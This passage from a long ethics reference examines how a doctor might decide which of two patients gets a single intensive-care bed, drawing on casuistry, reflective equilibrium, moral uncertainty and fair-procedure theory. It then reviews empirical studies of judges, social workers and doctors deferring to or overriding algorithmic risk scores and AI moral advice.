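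Courts reason by analogy even though, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out, judges can always find some difference between two cases. He adds that the law requires judges to be consistent in practice, and that they can often agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. A hospital could copy this approach by recording each contested decision and the reasons for it, so that a doctor who treats a later, similar case differently has to identify a relevant difference.

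### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Specification starts from principles and casuistry from cases. In reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous, people revise principles and judgments about cases in light of each other. They start with considered judgments, the ones they hold confidently when they are calm, informed and have nothing personal at stake, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they give up whichever seems less credible, and they repeat this until everything fits. Rawls thought they should also consider rival theories and the philosophical arguments for and against each, as the Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. Norman Daniels developed this wider version in 1979.

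Suppose the doctor starts with these three judgments:

- If two patients have the same chances, one who would live another 40 years should get the bed ahead of one who would live another year.
- A year of a disabled person's life counts as much as anybody else's.
- B should not lose the bed because of years lost to a disability.

The principle "maximise life-years" fits the first two judgments but conflicts with the last. A doctor who trusts the principle more can drop that judgment, in which case A gets the bed, while one who trusts the judgment more has to change the principle.

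Setting λ at 0.3 would give years less weight. B would then win, and a patient with 40 years ahead would still come before a patient with one. But if B's disability took away five years instead of two, A would win even at 0.3. The doctor would presumably object to that result too, so the lower weight gives the right answer in the original case without addressing the reason for the doctor's objection.

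The doctor could instead credit all patients with the years they would have had without their disabilities. B would then get the bed, even if the disability shortened B's life by five years. But a patient whose disability will cause death within a month of leaving intensive care would also be credited with years that nobody expects them to live, and might get the bed ahead of A. If the doctor can't accept this, the principle needs another change, perhaps to disregard a disability's effect on life expectancy only for patients likely to live at least a year. B would still get the bed, and the principle would be close to the Israeli guidance, which lets a patient's functioning count only as evidence about short-term survival. In the wider version of the method, the doctor would then have to answer a critic who asks why the limit is one year and not two.

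The main objection is that the result depends on where people start. A doctor who felt less strongly about disability would have dropped that judgment at the start and given the bed to A, and that doctor's views would be just as coherent. A consistent set of prejudices could also be in equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents the method as an account of when beliefs are justified, not when they are true. Some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, avoid relying on coherence alone by treating certain intuitive judgments as a revisable foundation. That helps only if the intuitions are reliable, but researchers have found that even professional philosophers judge hypothetical cases differently depending on the order they read them in.

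Considering rival theories can help people discover that their starting points were prejudices, but it takes time. The method therefore suits a committee writing triage policy much better than a doctor with two dying patients, who doesn't have that time.

### Acting on a moral view that might be wrong

Even after careful reflection, a doctor may be unsure whether hospitals should count lives or life-years. Moral uncertainty is being unsure which moral view is correct, and it can remain after every fact is known. It differs from a hard choice because the doctor thinks there may be a right answer but doesn't know what it is. For example, the doctor might have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 in counting life-years and 0.4 in counting lives.

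The simplest policy is to act on the view with the highest credence, which gives A the bed. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this policy My Favorite Theory and show that its result depends on how a person counts theories. Suppose the doctor realises that the life-years view has two versions, which differ slightly over how to treat years in the distant future. Both favour A, and the doctor gives each a credence of 0.3. Counting lives now has the highest credence, at 0.4, so B gets the bed, although the doctor is as confident as before that A should have it.

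The doctor can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is still A at 0.6. But that policy ignores how much is at stake on each view. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person choosing between two options. The person is 51 per cent confident in a view on which the first is slightly wrong and the second is permissible, and 49 per cent confident in a view on which the first is permissible and the second is gravely wrong. It seems reckless to risk a grave wrong by choosing the second option just because it is two percentage points more likely to be permissible.

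Their default alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option on a given view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is correct. The doctor multiplies this by the credence in the view, and adds up the results for all the views:

EC(x) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(x)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of option x according to that theory. The calculation has the same form as an ordinary expected value, with moral theories in place of possible states of the world.

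MacAskill and colleagues defend this parallel with the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. Sophie is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her uncertainty is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different decisions, Sophie would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

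Some philosophers, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole approach because they think what a person ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on how confident the person is in it. They may be right about what would be best, but their position is little help to a doctor who doesn't know which moral view is true and has to act anyway.

In the one-bed case, the life-years view favours A by 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6 life-years, and the lives view favours B by 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 lives. The doctor can't compare these figures without a common unit. Let v be the number of life-years that one life is worth. Weighted by the doctor's credences, the two advantages are:

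- for A: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- for B: 0.4 × 0.05 × v = 0.02v

They are equal when v = 18, so the bed goes to A if a life is worth fewer than 18 life-years and to B if it is worth more.

Neither view supplies a value for v. On the life-years view, a life is worth the number of years the patient has left, which is 10 for A and 8 for B. On the lives view, years don't matter, so there is no rate for converting lives into years. If the doctor sets v at 9, the average of the two patients' remaining years, A wins by 0.36 to 0.18. If the doctor sets it at 40, about half an ordinary lifespan, B wins by 0.80 to 0.36. The value of v at which the choice flips also depends on the doctor's credence in the life-years view. It is 12 at a credence of 0.5, 28 at 0.7 and 48 at 0.8. Few doctors could say confidently whether their credence was 0.6 or 0.7.

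This is the strongest objection to the method, and MacAskill and colleagues take it seriously. They show how hard it can be to find an exchange rate even between similar views. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both agree that saving two people with identical prospects is twice as good as saving one, but this does not give them a common unit, because the exchange rate depends on whose lives are at stake. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If both are 64, saving one is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian,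 so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

When no true exchange rate exists, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting. It rescales the theories' scores so that each theory has the same variance (a measure of spread), then maximises the expected score as before. This is meant to give theories with equal credence equal influence. With only two options, each theory's preferred patient scores +1 after rescaling and the other scores −1. A's expected score is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and B's is −0.2, so A gets the bed.

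In a choice between two options, variance voting always picks the one more likely to be right, however much is at stake. For these patients, it treats 0.6 life-years and 0.05 lives as equally important, which in effect sets v at 12. If A stood to live 40 years instead of 10, v would be 312. MacAskill and colleagues would answer that they are offering a fair way to decide when theories can't be compared, not a discovery about what a life is worth. They also considered rescaling over all conceivable options, which would keep v fixed, but tentatively rejected it, partly because nobody could do the calculation.

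The figure of v = 18 is still useful as a check. If A would live another 14 years, the flip point would rise to 78, and a doctor who thought no plausible value of v was that high could give A the bed without choosing an exact value. With the original figures, plausible values lie on both sides of 18, so the calculation doesn't settle the case.

It is also unclear whose credences should count. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Alice wonders whether to spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets to protect children from malaria. It seems natural for her to rely on her own moral doubts when spending her own money. But B could fairly ask why one doctor's credence of 0.6 should decide who gets a bed in a public hospital.

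### A fair procedure when people disagree

Daniels also worked with the psychiatrist James Sabin on what a health service should do when people can't agree on principles for rationing. They proposed four conditions, together called accountability for reasonableness, that make a decision legitimate even for people who think it's wrong.

| Condition | What it requires | In the one-bed case |
|---|---|---|
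| Publicity | The public can see decisions that limit care, and the reasons for them | The hospital publishes its objective, including any λ, before A and B arrive |
| Relevance | The reasons explain how the service tries to meet its population's varied needs with limited resources | Saving lives and saving life-years both qualify, but rewarding donors to the hospital does not |
| Appeals and revision | People can challenge a decision, and the service has a way to resolve disputes and change its policy | B's family can get a prompt second opinion, and disability groups can contest the rule |
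| Regulation | Voluntary or public oversight ensures that the service meets the other conditions | Someone outside the ward checks the records |

A service can publish a great deal and still not disclose enough. The British liver scheme published a list of characteristics, but the list did not show that inpatient status had stopped counting for patients without cancer.

The hospital could legitimately give the bed to either patient, as long as the rule it followed met all four of these conditions and was legal. A gets the bed if the hospital has adopted and published a rule that counts life-years, and B gets it if the rule counts lives.

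The most serious objection to relying on a fair procedure is that it can produce an unfair result. A committee could publish a rule that is unjust to disabled people, give a plausible reason for it, hear every appeal and reject them all. The relevance condition would stop a rule that favoured donors, but it is too loose to exclude many of the rules that people argue about. A defender of the procedure can reply that if people shared a standard for recognising the right result, the hospital could use that standard directly. This is a good reply in an ethical grey zone, where no accepted rule settles the matter, but it fails when an option violates a constraint, because following a careful procedure doesn't make discrimination acceptable.

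In intensive care, an appeal may also come too late. A patient who is refused a drug for a slow disease can wait for an appeal, but B may die before a committee meets. Appeals in intensive care mostly help by changing the rule for later patients, so the hospital has to get more right in advance.

### What the hospital owes the patient who loses

Suppose the doctor has reasoned well and given the bed to A. Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that even a right decision can sacrifice a real claim, so the decision-maker may still owe something or fittingly feel regret. Philosophers call this the moral remainder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture.

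Williams compares conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. Someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is Sunday, when the shop is always closed, has to give up one of the beliefs, and has no reason to miss it afterwards. Someone who wants both to stay at home and to travel can do only one, and may go on wanting the other. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who killed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon was right to do it, he might lie awake at night, and this wouldn't mean he doubted his decision.

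Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why a person should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. The objection has some force, because people routinely set aside defeated reasons without regret. Someone who chooses a pear over a banana, for example, has no cause to regret not choosing the banana.

In the one-bed case, the missing step may come from the difference between cancelling a claim and outweighing it. If B recovers overnight and no longer needs intensive care, B's claim to the bed is cancelled and nobody owes B anything because of it. If the bed goes to A because A's claim is slightly stronger, B still needs intensive care just as much. Unlike the banana, B had a claim as a person, and the hospital has left it unmet. A utilitarian could still say that regret is only a useful habit that keeps doctors from becoming careless about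 the patients they turn away. The doctor should behave much the same on either account.

Regret is different from guilt. In a later example of Williams's, a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong runs over a child. The driver will feel something a bystander would not, and it would be strange if the driver didn't, but most philosophers deny that the driver should feel guilty. A doctor who has chosen properly is in a similar position. The doctor also shouldn't treat the bad feeling as evidence that B should have had the bed, since giving B the bed would have left the same feeling about A.

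What the doctor and the hospital owe B is mostly practical:

- the best care available outside intensive care, including relief of pain and breathlessness
- a search for a bed elsewhere, and a new decision if one comes free
- an honest explanation, to B or B's family, of how they made the decision, in terms that don't suggest B's life mattered less
- a record of the case that reaches the people who set the tool's objective and fund the beds.

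The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral conflicts give people a reason to arrange things so that fewer arise. A hospital that turns away a patient like B every week and keeps no count of these cases is neglecting part of what it owes those patients, even if its doctors choose well each time.

### An order for using the methods (this reference's synthesis)

No author cited above proposes this sequence. It puts quick checks before slow ones and uses a fair procedure only for what argument has failed to settle. A hospital can work through steps 3 to 6 when it writes its policy, so that a doctor on a night shift has much less to do.

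1. Find out what the disagreement is about. Correct any wrong figures, and rule out any option that violates a constraint.
2. Look for another option that would be nearly as good on every view under consideration. If an ambulance could safely take one patient to a free bed in the next town, the choice between A and B might disappear.
3. Write down the conflicting norms and specify them for this case. If the hospital has already adopted a specification that covers the case, start from that one.
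4. Compare the case with settled ones, including the hospital's own past decisions, and name the differences that matter.
5. If the specified norms and the comparisons point to different patients, revise whichever is less credible, and check what the revision would imply for other patients.
6. If doubt remains between moral views, work out where the answer flips. Accept the result if every plausible exchange rate gives the same one. For A and B, reasonable people could put v on either side of 18, so this step gives no answer.
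7. Use the procedure that the hospital adopted and published in advance, provided it meets the four conditions. This might be a priority rule or a lottery. If there is no such procedure, get a second doctor's view, decide, and write down the reason in words that both patients could read.
8. Attend to the patient who did not get the bed, and report the case to whoever can change the policy or the number of beds.

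## When to follow the recommendation against one's own view

Deference means following a recommendation because the system gave it, whether one disagrees with it or has no view of the case. A doctor who has thought hard about the one-bed case and favours B may still have good reason to defer to a tool that recommends A. The tool may predict better than the doctor, whose view may have been influenced by a bad night or the previous patient. Patients in the same position arguably deserve the same answer whoever is on duty, and the doctor may have no right to replace an objective that others were entitled to set.

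### What each argument covers

Suppose a tool correctly predicts whether a patient will survive in 80 per cent of cases, and a doctor does so in 70 per cent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the tool is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

If the doctor and the tool tend to make mistakes about the same patients, the chance that the tool is right is higher still. Feeling sure doesn't help the doctor much, because the doctor presumably felt sure in many of the 70 per cent of disagreements where the tool was right. To override the tool's prediction, the doctor needs a reason to think that this disagreement is unusual, such as a wrong figure in the record or a relevant fact that the tool doesn't take into account. But the tool's accuracy doesn't help settle a dispute about the objective, or about whether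 a constraint rules an option out.

People also decide similar cases differently for no good reason. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm trained to predict what bail judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. It made better decisions than the judges themselves. When judges departed from their usual practice, they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from knowing things the algorithm didn't. This is a good argument against acting on a hunch, but a much weaker one against an objection that the doctor can explain and would raise again in a similar case.

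Inconsistent decisions can be unfair even when nobody makes a mistake. If 60 per cent of a hospital's doctors would give patient A the bed and 40 per cent would give it to patient B, and each doctor follows their own view, then who lives depends partly on which doctor is on duty. A tool gives the same answer on every shift, but it treats patients alike only if they match on the information it records. The American health software that predicted cost disadvantaged Black patients even though it applied the same formula to everyone.

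Equal treatment limits how a doctor can act on an objection to the algorithm's objective. A doctor who gives B the bed because years should not count must be willing to ignore years for the next patient too, and so must the doctor's colleagues. Otherwise, B benefits from one doctor's opinion and a similar patient on the next shift does not. Selective deference can leave people worse off than having no tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, cites Alex Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode predictions of low and moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely, and the racial gap in incarceration grew.

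Only the argument from authority gives someone a reason to follow an objective they think is mistaken. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, combined predictions about defendants with local policies and values, the requirements of state law and the county's resources. A judge who ignored that combination because they disliked it would be replacing the county's priorities with their own. Schauer's point about who may rewrite the Constitution applies to this judge too.

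This argument works only if someone with the authority to choose the objective actually chose it. If a five-year cut-off exists because the data covered only five years, or a threshold is at 0.5 because a programmer left it there, a doctor who rejects it isn't overriding anyone's considered decision. A hospital committee also can't authorise its staff to break the law. The people who set an objective may also have wanted exceptions. Dane County made its recommendations non-binding, so a judge who departs from one for a good reason is using a power the county left in place.

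Some people defer to a recommendation because it protects them from blame, and Albright reports results consistent with this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. But protection from blame does not justify the decision.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The best evidence on overrides comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better on both accuracy and fairness.

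The 2023 working-paper version covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all cases.

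Comparing the judges with the algorithm is harder than it looks. If a judge detains somebody whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the fact that the court's shift system assigns cases to judges more or less at random. For a given cut-off score, they looked at how many defendants at or below it each judge released, and how many of those released went on to miss court or be rearrested. They then extended the pattern across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cut-off, which is what the algorithm would do. Repeating this for many cut-offs gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate. Each judge's result is

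Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Mₛ₍ⱼ₎

where Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge j released, and Mₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. A positive result means that the judge did worse. Because the release rates are equal, a judge doesn't lose marks for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers, only for picking the wrong people to release.

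On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than the algorithm's. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The two groups also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed from the weaker judges in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight than the weaker judges did to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. In court, they ordered treatment or counselling more often and demanded money less often.

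The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which predict a good deal. They also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, and released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) shows their release rate down by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The better judges showed no such reaction.

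Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The useful extra information was mostly on paper, and none of it came from reading a defendant's face. A judge who had Meehl's broken-leg example in mind could have looked for that information in the documents.

A judge can't easily tell which group they belong to. The data are too limited to rate most judges individually, so the shares of 90 and 10 per cent are estimates for the judges as a whole. Long service doesn't reliably show which group a judge is in either. Without other evidence, a judge in this court should assume that their overrides probably make the predictions worse, and should depart from the algorithm only because of the kind of specific, relevant fact the better judges used.

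### A tool that did not help

That advice does not apply to every court. The Dane County officials tested their tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomised trial with Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues. From 2017 to 2019, the judge received the tool's scores and recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The judge chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail.

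*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the interim data. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of hearings without the tool and in about 25 per cent with it, so the judge moved towards the recommendations. But the share of wrong decisions stayed about the same. A wrong decision means cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, or a signature bond for someone who would not.

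The tool on its own would probably have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the two while varying how bad unnecessary bail is relative to a missed problem case, from 0.01 to 100 times as bad. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35. Below these thresholds the comparison is unclear, and the evidence did not clearly favour the tool at any weight they tried.

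An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the recommendations might be too severe unless the county considered misconduct very harmful.

In the final results, Danser and colleagues found that 45 per cent of defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime received a signature bond when the tool was available, compared with 58 per cent when it wasn't. Yet new criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of all cases with the tool and 27 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the scores separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, and that bail made little difference to defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would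 misbehave with a signature bond but behave with bail.

The two bail studies are compatible, even though judges did worse than the algorithm in one city and better in the other, because they measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which tested who ranked defendants better by risk. The Wisconsin study assessed the tool's recommendations as they stood, including the county's choice of how much risk to accept. In the hearings held without the tool, the judge required cash bail for 25 per cent of defendants, while the tool would have recommended it for 36 per cent. A tool that is stricter than the judge will recommend more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants equally well.

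Before deferring, a judge needs to find out whether the tool ranks people well in this court and who decided how strict its threshold should be. If the ranking is good but the threshold is an arbitrary default, the judge could follow the ranking and still disagree with the threshold. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research on courts and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

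### Child protection

Child-protection agencies receive far more reports than they can investigate. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score to help staff decide which to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong information into the software, so staff had seen miscalculated scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues first studied the episode in a 2020 conference paper, and in a fuller analysis Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The screeners also had the caller's account and the family's records, and apparently noticed when the score didn't fit this information. Their decisions produced much smaller racial and economic disparities than the scores alone would have. This is evidence that people can catch wrong inputs,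 although most of the errors were mild and the episode was not a planned experiment.

Two randomised trials now give better evidence on whether such scores help. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 reflecting the chance that the agency would take a child into foster care within two years. The score was based almost entirely on past records and did not include the new allegation, which the workers had.

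Children later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child, when the team could see their household's score. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.068). The evidence was slightly stronger for a combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

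The workers achieved this without following the score's apparent recommendations. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before. But the workers chose better among children with similar scores. The children they left alone came to less harm than those left alone by teams without the tool, and investigators found injuries more often in the homes they visited. With the score available, workers also wrote more in their notes about who had custody, the other children in the household and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current report.

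There are also good reasons not to investigate simply in order of risk. The agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report, so another visit might have added little. A risk score estimates how much danger a child is in, not how much an investigation would reduce it. The score also doesn't take some constraints into account. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score, and a call about a child with a long history may not describe abuse or neglect at all.

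Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, such as that no child would be harmed by losing an investigation that workers had ordered. Even so, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who could see the score, although the difference was too small to be sure that it did worse. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to their children any further.

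In the other trial, staff decisions did move towards the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With access to a score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

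Fewer reports are a less direct sign of safety than fewer injuries. In Colorado, injuries fell without a significant change in repeat reports, and Grimon and Mills warn that such reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare. Foster care could also reduce reports just by moving a child to a different home. Still, the two trials together reasonably support showing staff a score, but not requiring staff to obey it. Neither trial tested such a requirement, and the Colorado workers did well while following their own judgment about whom to visit.

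### Overrides made for another reason

All these studies judge decisions by an outcome that researchers can measure, such as rearrests or hospital visits. If a decision-maker was also pursuing another goal, the evaluation leaves it out, and they look less competent than they are. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias.

If the tool recommended giving the bed to A in a hundred pairs of patients exactly like A and B, and a doctor overrode it each time, an auditor who counts life-years would report that the overrides lost 60 life-years (500 − 440). One who counts lives would report that they saved 5 lives (55 − 50). Both auditors would be correct, but to show whether the doctor was right, they would have to say how many life-years a life is worth, which the doctor and the tool's designers disagree about.

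The problem is less serious for the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied. The law allowed those judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a judge who detained people for some other reason was failing at the job. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't prove the judge was bad at predicting misconduct, and add that judges may pursue several aims at sentencing, which makes a comparison with a single-purpose algorithm much harder. Rationing beds is more like sentencing, unless the hospital has legitimately adopted one objective.

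Anyone who predicts badly could use the excuse that they were pursuing other values, and a doctor might sincerely believe it. But a claim about values usually has checkable consequences. If a doctor overrides the life-years tool to save more lives, the overrides should save more lives. If a judge says that violent crime matters more than missed court dates, the judge's record on violent crime should be better than the overall record.

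Angelova and colleagues ran such checks and found that the judges' results were much the same when missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests were examined separately, and across defendants' race, age and level of education. Kleinberg and colleagues found in a simulation that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. So a judge could not easily defend the existing decisions by appealing to racial equality or to the seriousness of particular crimes.

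The weaker judges' reaction to unrelated violent cases is even harder to excuse. It isn't plausible that a defendant deserves to stay in jail because of what a stranger did last week. A value that explains a pattern of overrides should apply to the same kinds of case every week.

These checks don't work for every value. A doctor who refuses to let B's disability count against B is respecting a constraint, and this may not save more lives or life-years. The records can still show whether the doctor does the same for other disabled patients, including those the doctor finds difficult. Deciding whether the constraint is correct takes an argument, which a hospital would never consider if it judged its doctors only by outcomes.

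### Taking someone else's word on a moral question

So far the doctor has deferred on predictions, or followed a policy while still disagreeing with it. A doctor who believes that A should get the bed because the tool, or the committee behind it, recommended this is deferring more radically. Philosophers discuss this as moral testimony. Sarah McGrath uses the term "pure moral deference" for relying on another person for the moral judgment itself and not for facts that bear on it. Accepting on a specialist's word that years should count is deference in this sense, but trusting the specialist's estimate of B's chances is not.

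Most people find it odd to trust someone else's judgment on a moral question. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who realises that eating meat raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that it is wrong, and she believes it. Nobody would object if she had asked the friend about train times. Hills (2013) considers several explanations for the difference in *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Or people may have reason not to rely on moral testimony, because doing so damages their character or because they should use their own moral understanding.

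Hills describes moral understanding as grasping why something is right or wrong, which includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to a new case. A person may know that eating meat is wrong and still be unable to say whether the reason extends to fish. Similarly, a doctor who believes that patient A should get the bed only because a committee said so couldn't tell whether the committee's reason still applied if the next patient's shorter life expectancy came from poverty instead of disability.

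Another difficulty, raised by McGrath, is that we can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's record we have to rely on our own moral judgments, which are the ones in doubt. If an adviser often disagrees with us, we can't work out from the record alone whether the adviser is wiser than we are or simply wrong.

Other philosophers think the worry about deference is exaggerated. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often have good reason to ask for moral advice, for instance when they suspect self-interest is distorting their view. David Enoch argues that if somebody else is more likely to be right, refusing to defer means accepting a higher risk of wronging people. His argument is powerful in medicine, where it would be self-indulgent for a doctor to get a life-and-death decision wrong for the sake of reasoning independently.

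Enoch's argument applies only if there is reason to think that the adviser is more likely to be right, and in the one-bed case the doctor may have a modest reason to think so. A committee that spent months hearing from disabled patients, lawyers and intensive-care staff has probably considered objections that a tired doctor would miss. But a careful committee at another hospital may have reached the opposite conclusion. If so, each committee's verdict is fairly weak evidence, and the doctor would learn more from the committees' reasons than from their verdicts. If neither patient has the stronger claim, there is no right answer, but the decision of the committee at the doctor's own hospital can still bind the doctor as a policy.

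The tool is a worse source of moral advice than the committee, because its designers decided to count life-years before it calculated anything. A doctor who treats its ranking as moral advice is relying on the designers' judgment without having heard their reasons.

A language model can give reasons, so it looks more like an adviser. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) recounts an argument by Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank that any such adviser has to assume either that moral facts exist independently of what people think or that they depend on human attitudes and practices. If it assumes independent facts but has no reliable way to discover them, it may mistake a bias for a moral fact. This is McGrath's difficulty again, and a more capable model doesn't automatically remove it. A computer can check a model's proof of a theorem, but nobody has a comparable check for whether two years of A's life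 should outweigh B's better chance of benefiting.

One response is to have the model work from the user's own principles. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that this could turn it into an echo chamber, and that leaving the decision to the model could let people's moral abilities waste away. It proposes that a model help by showing people sound moral reasoning. This makes sense on Hills's account, because someone who follows the reasoning gains understanding and no longer has to take the conclusion on trust.

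*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice about a moral dilemma influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both when the dilemmas came from everyday life. A doctor who changes their mind after reading a model's argument can't assume the argument persuaded them. One test is to try explaining the conclusion, without the model, to a colleague who disagrees.

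Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* describes a further objection to moral advice from machines, made by Robert Sparrow. He thinks moral authority belongs to people who show wisdom and compassion and can "stand behind their words", and that we need to see someone's face and hear their voice to judge whether they have these qualities. Requiring a face and voice seems too strict, since people have long taken moral guidance from books by authors they never met. But standing behind one's words matters to B's family. If the doctor follows a life-years policy without believing in it, the family can reasonably ask to speak to someone who does believe in it.

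## How a recommendation changes the judgment of the person who receives it

Doctors can weigh a recommendation against their own view of a case only if they have already formed one, and on a busy ward they may read the tool's answer first. A doctor who reads that patient A scores 5.0 and patient B scores 4.4 before seeing either will tend to start with A ranked first and look for reasons to change the order. A doctor who has just left B's bedside may start with B ranked first. Psychologists call this influence of a starting point anchoring, and it can lead two doctors with the same values to different decisions because one opened the software earlier.

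Anchoring is one source of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 per cent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent with a traditional checklist. In another experiment, wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

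Those tasks have right answers, so the researchers could count the errors. Researchers cannot measure who should have had the bed, so to detect an influence on moral judgment they have to compare people who received different advice, or the same people before and after receiving it.

### Sharing the blame

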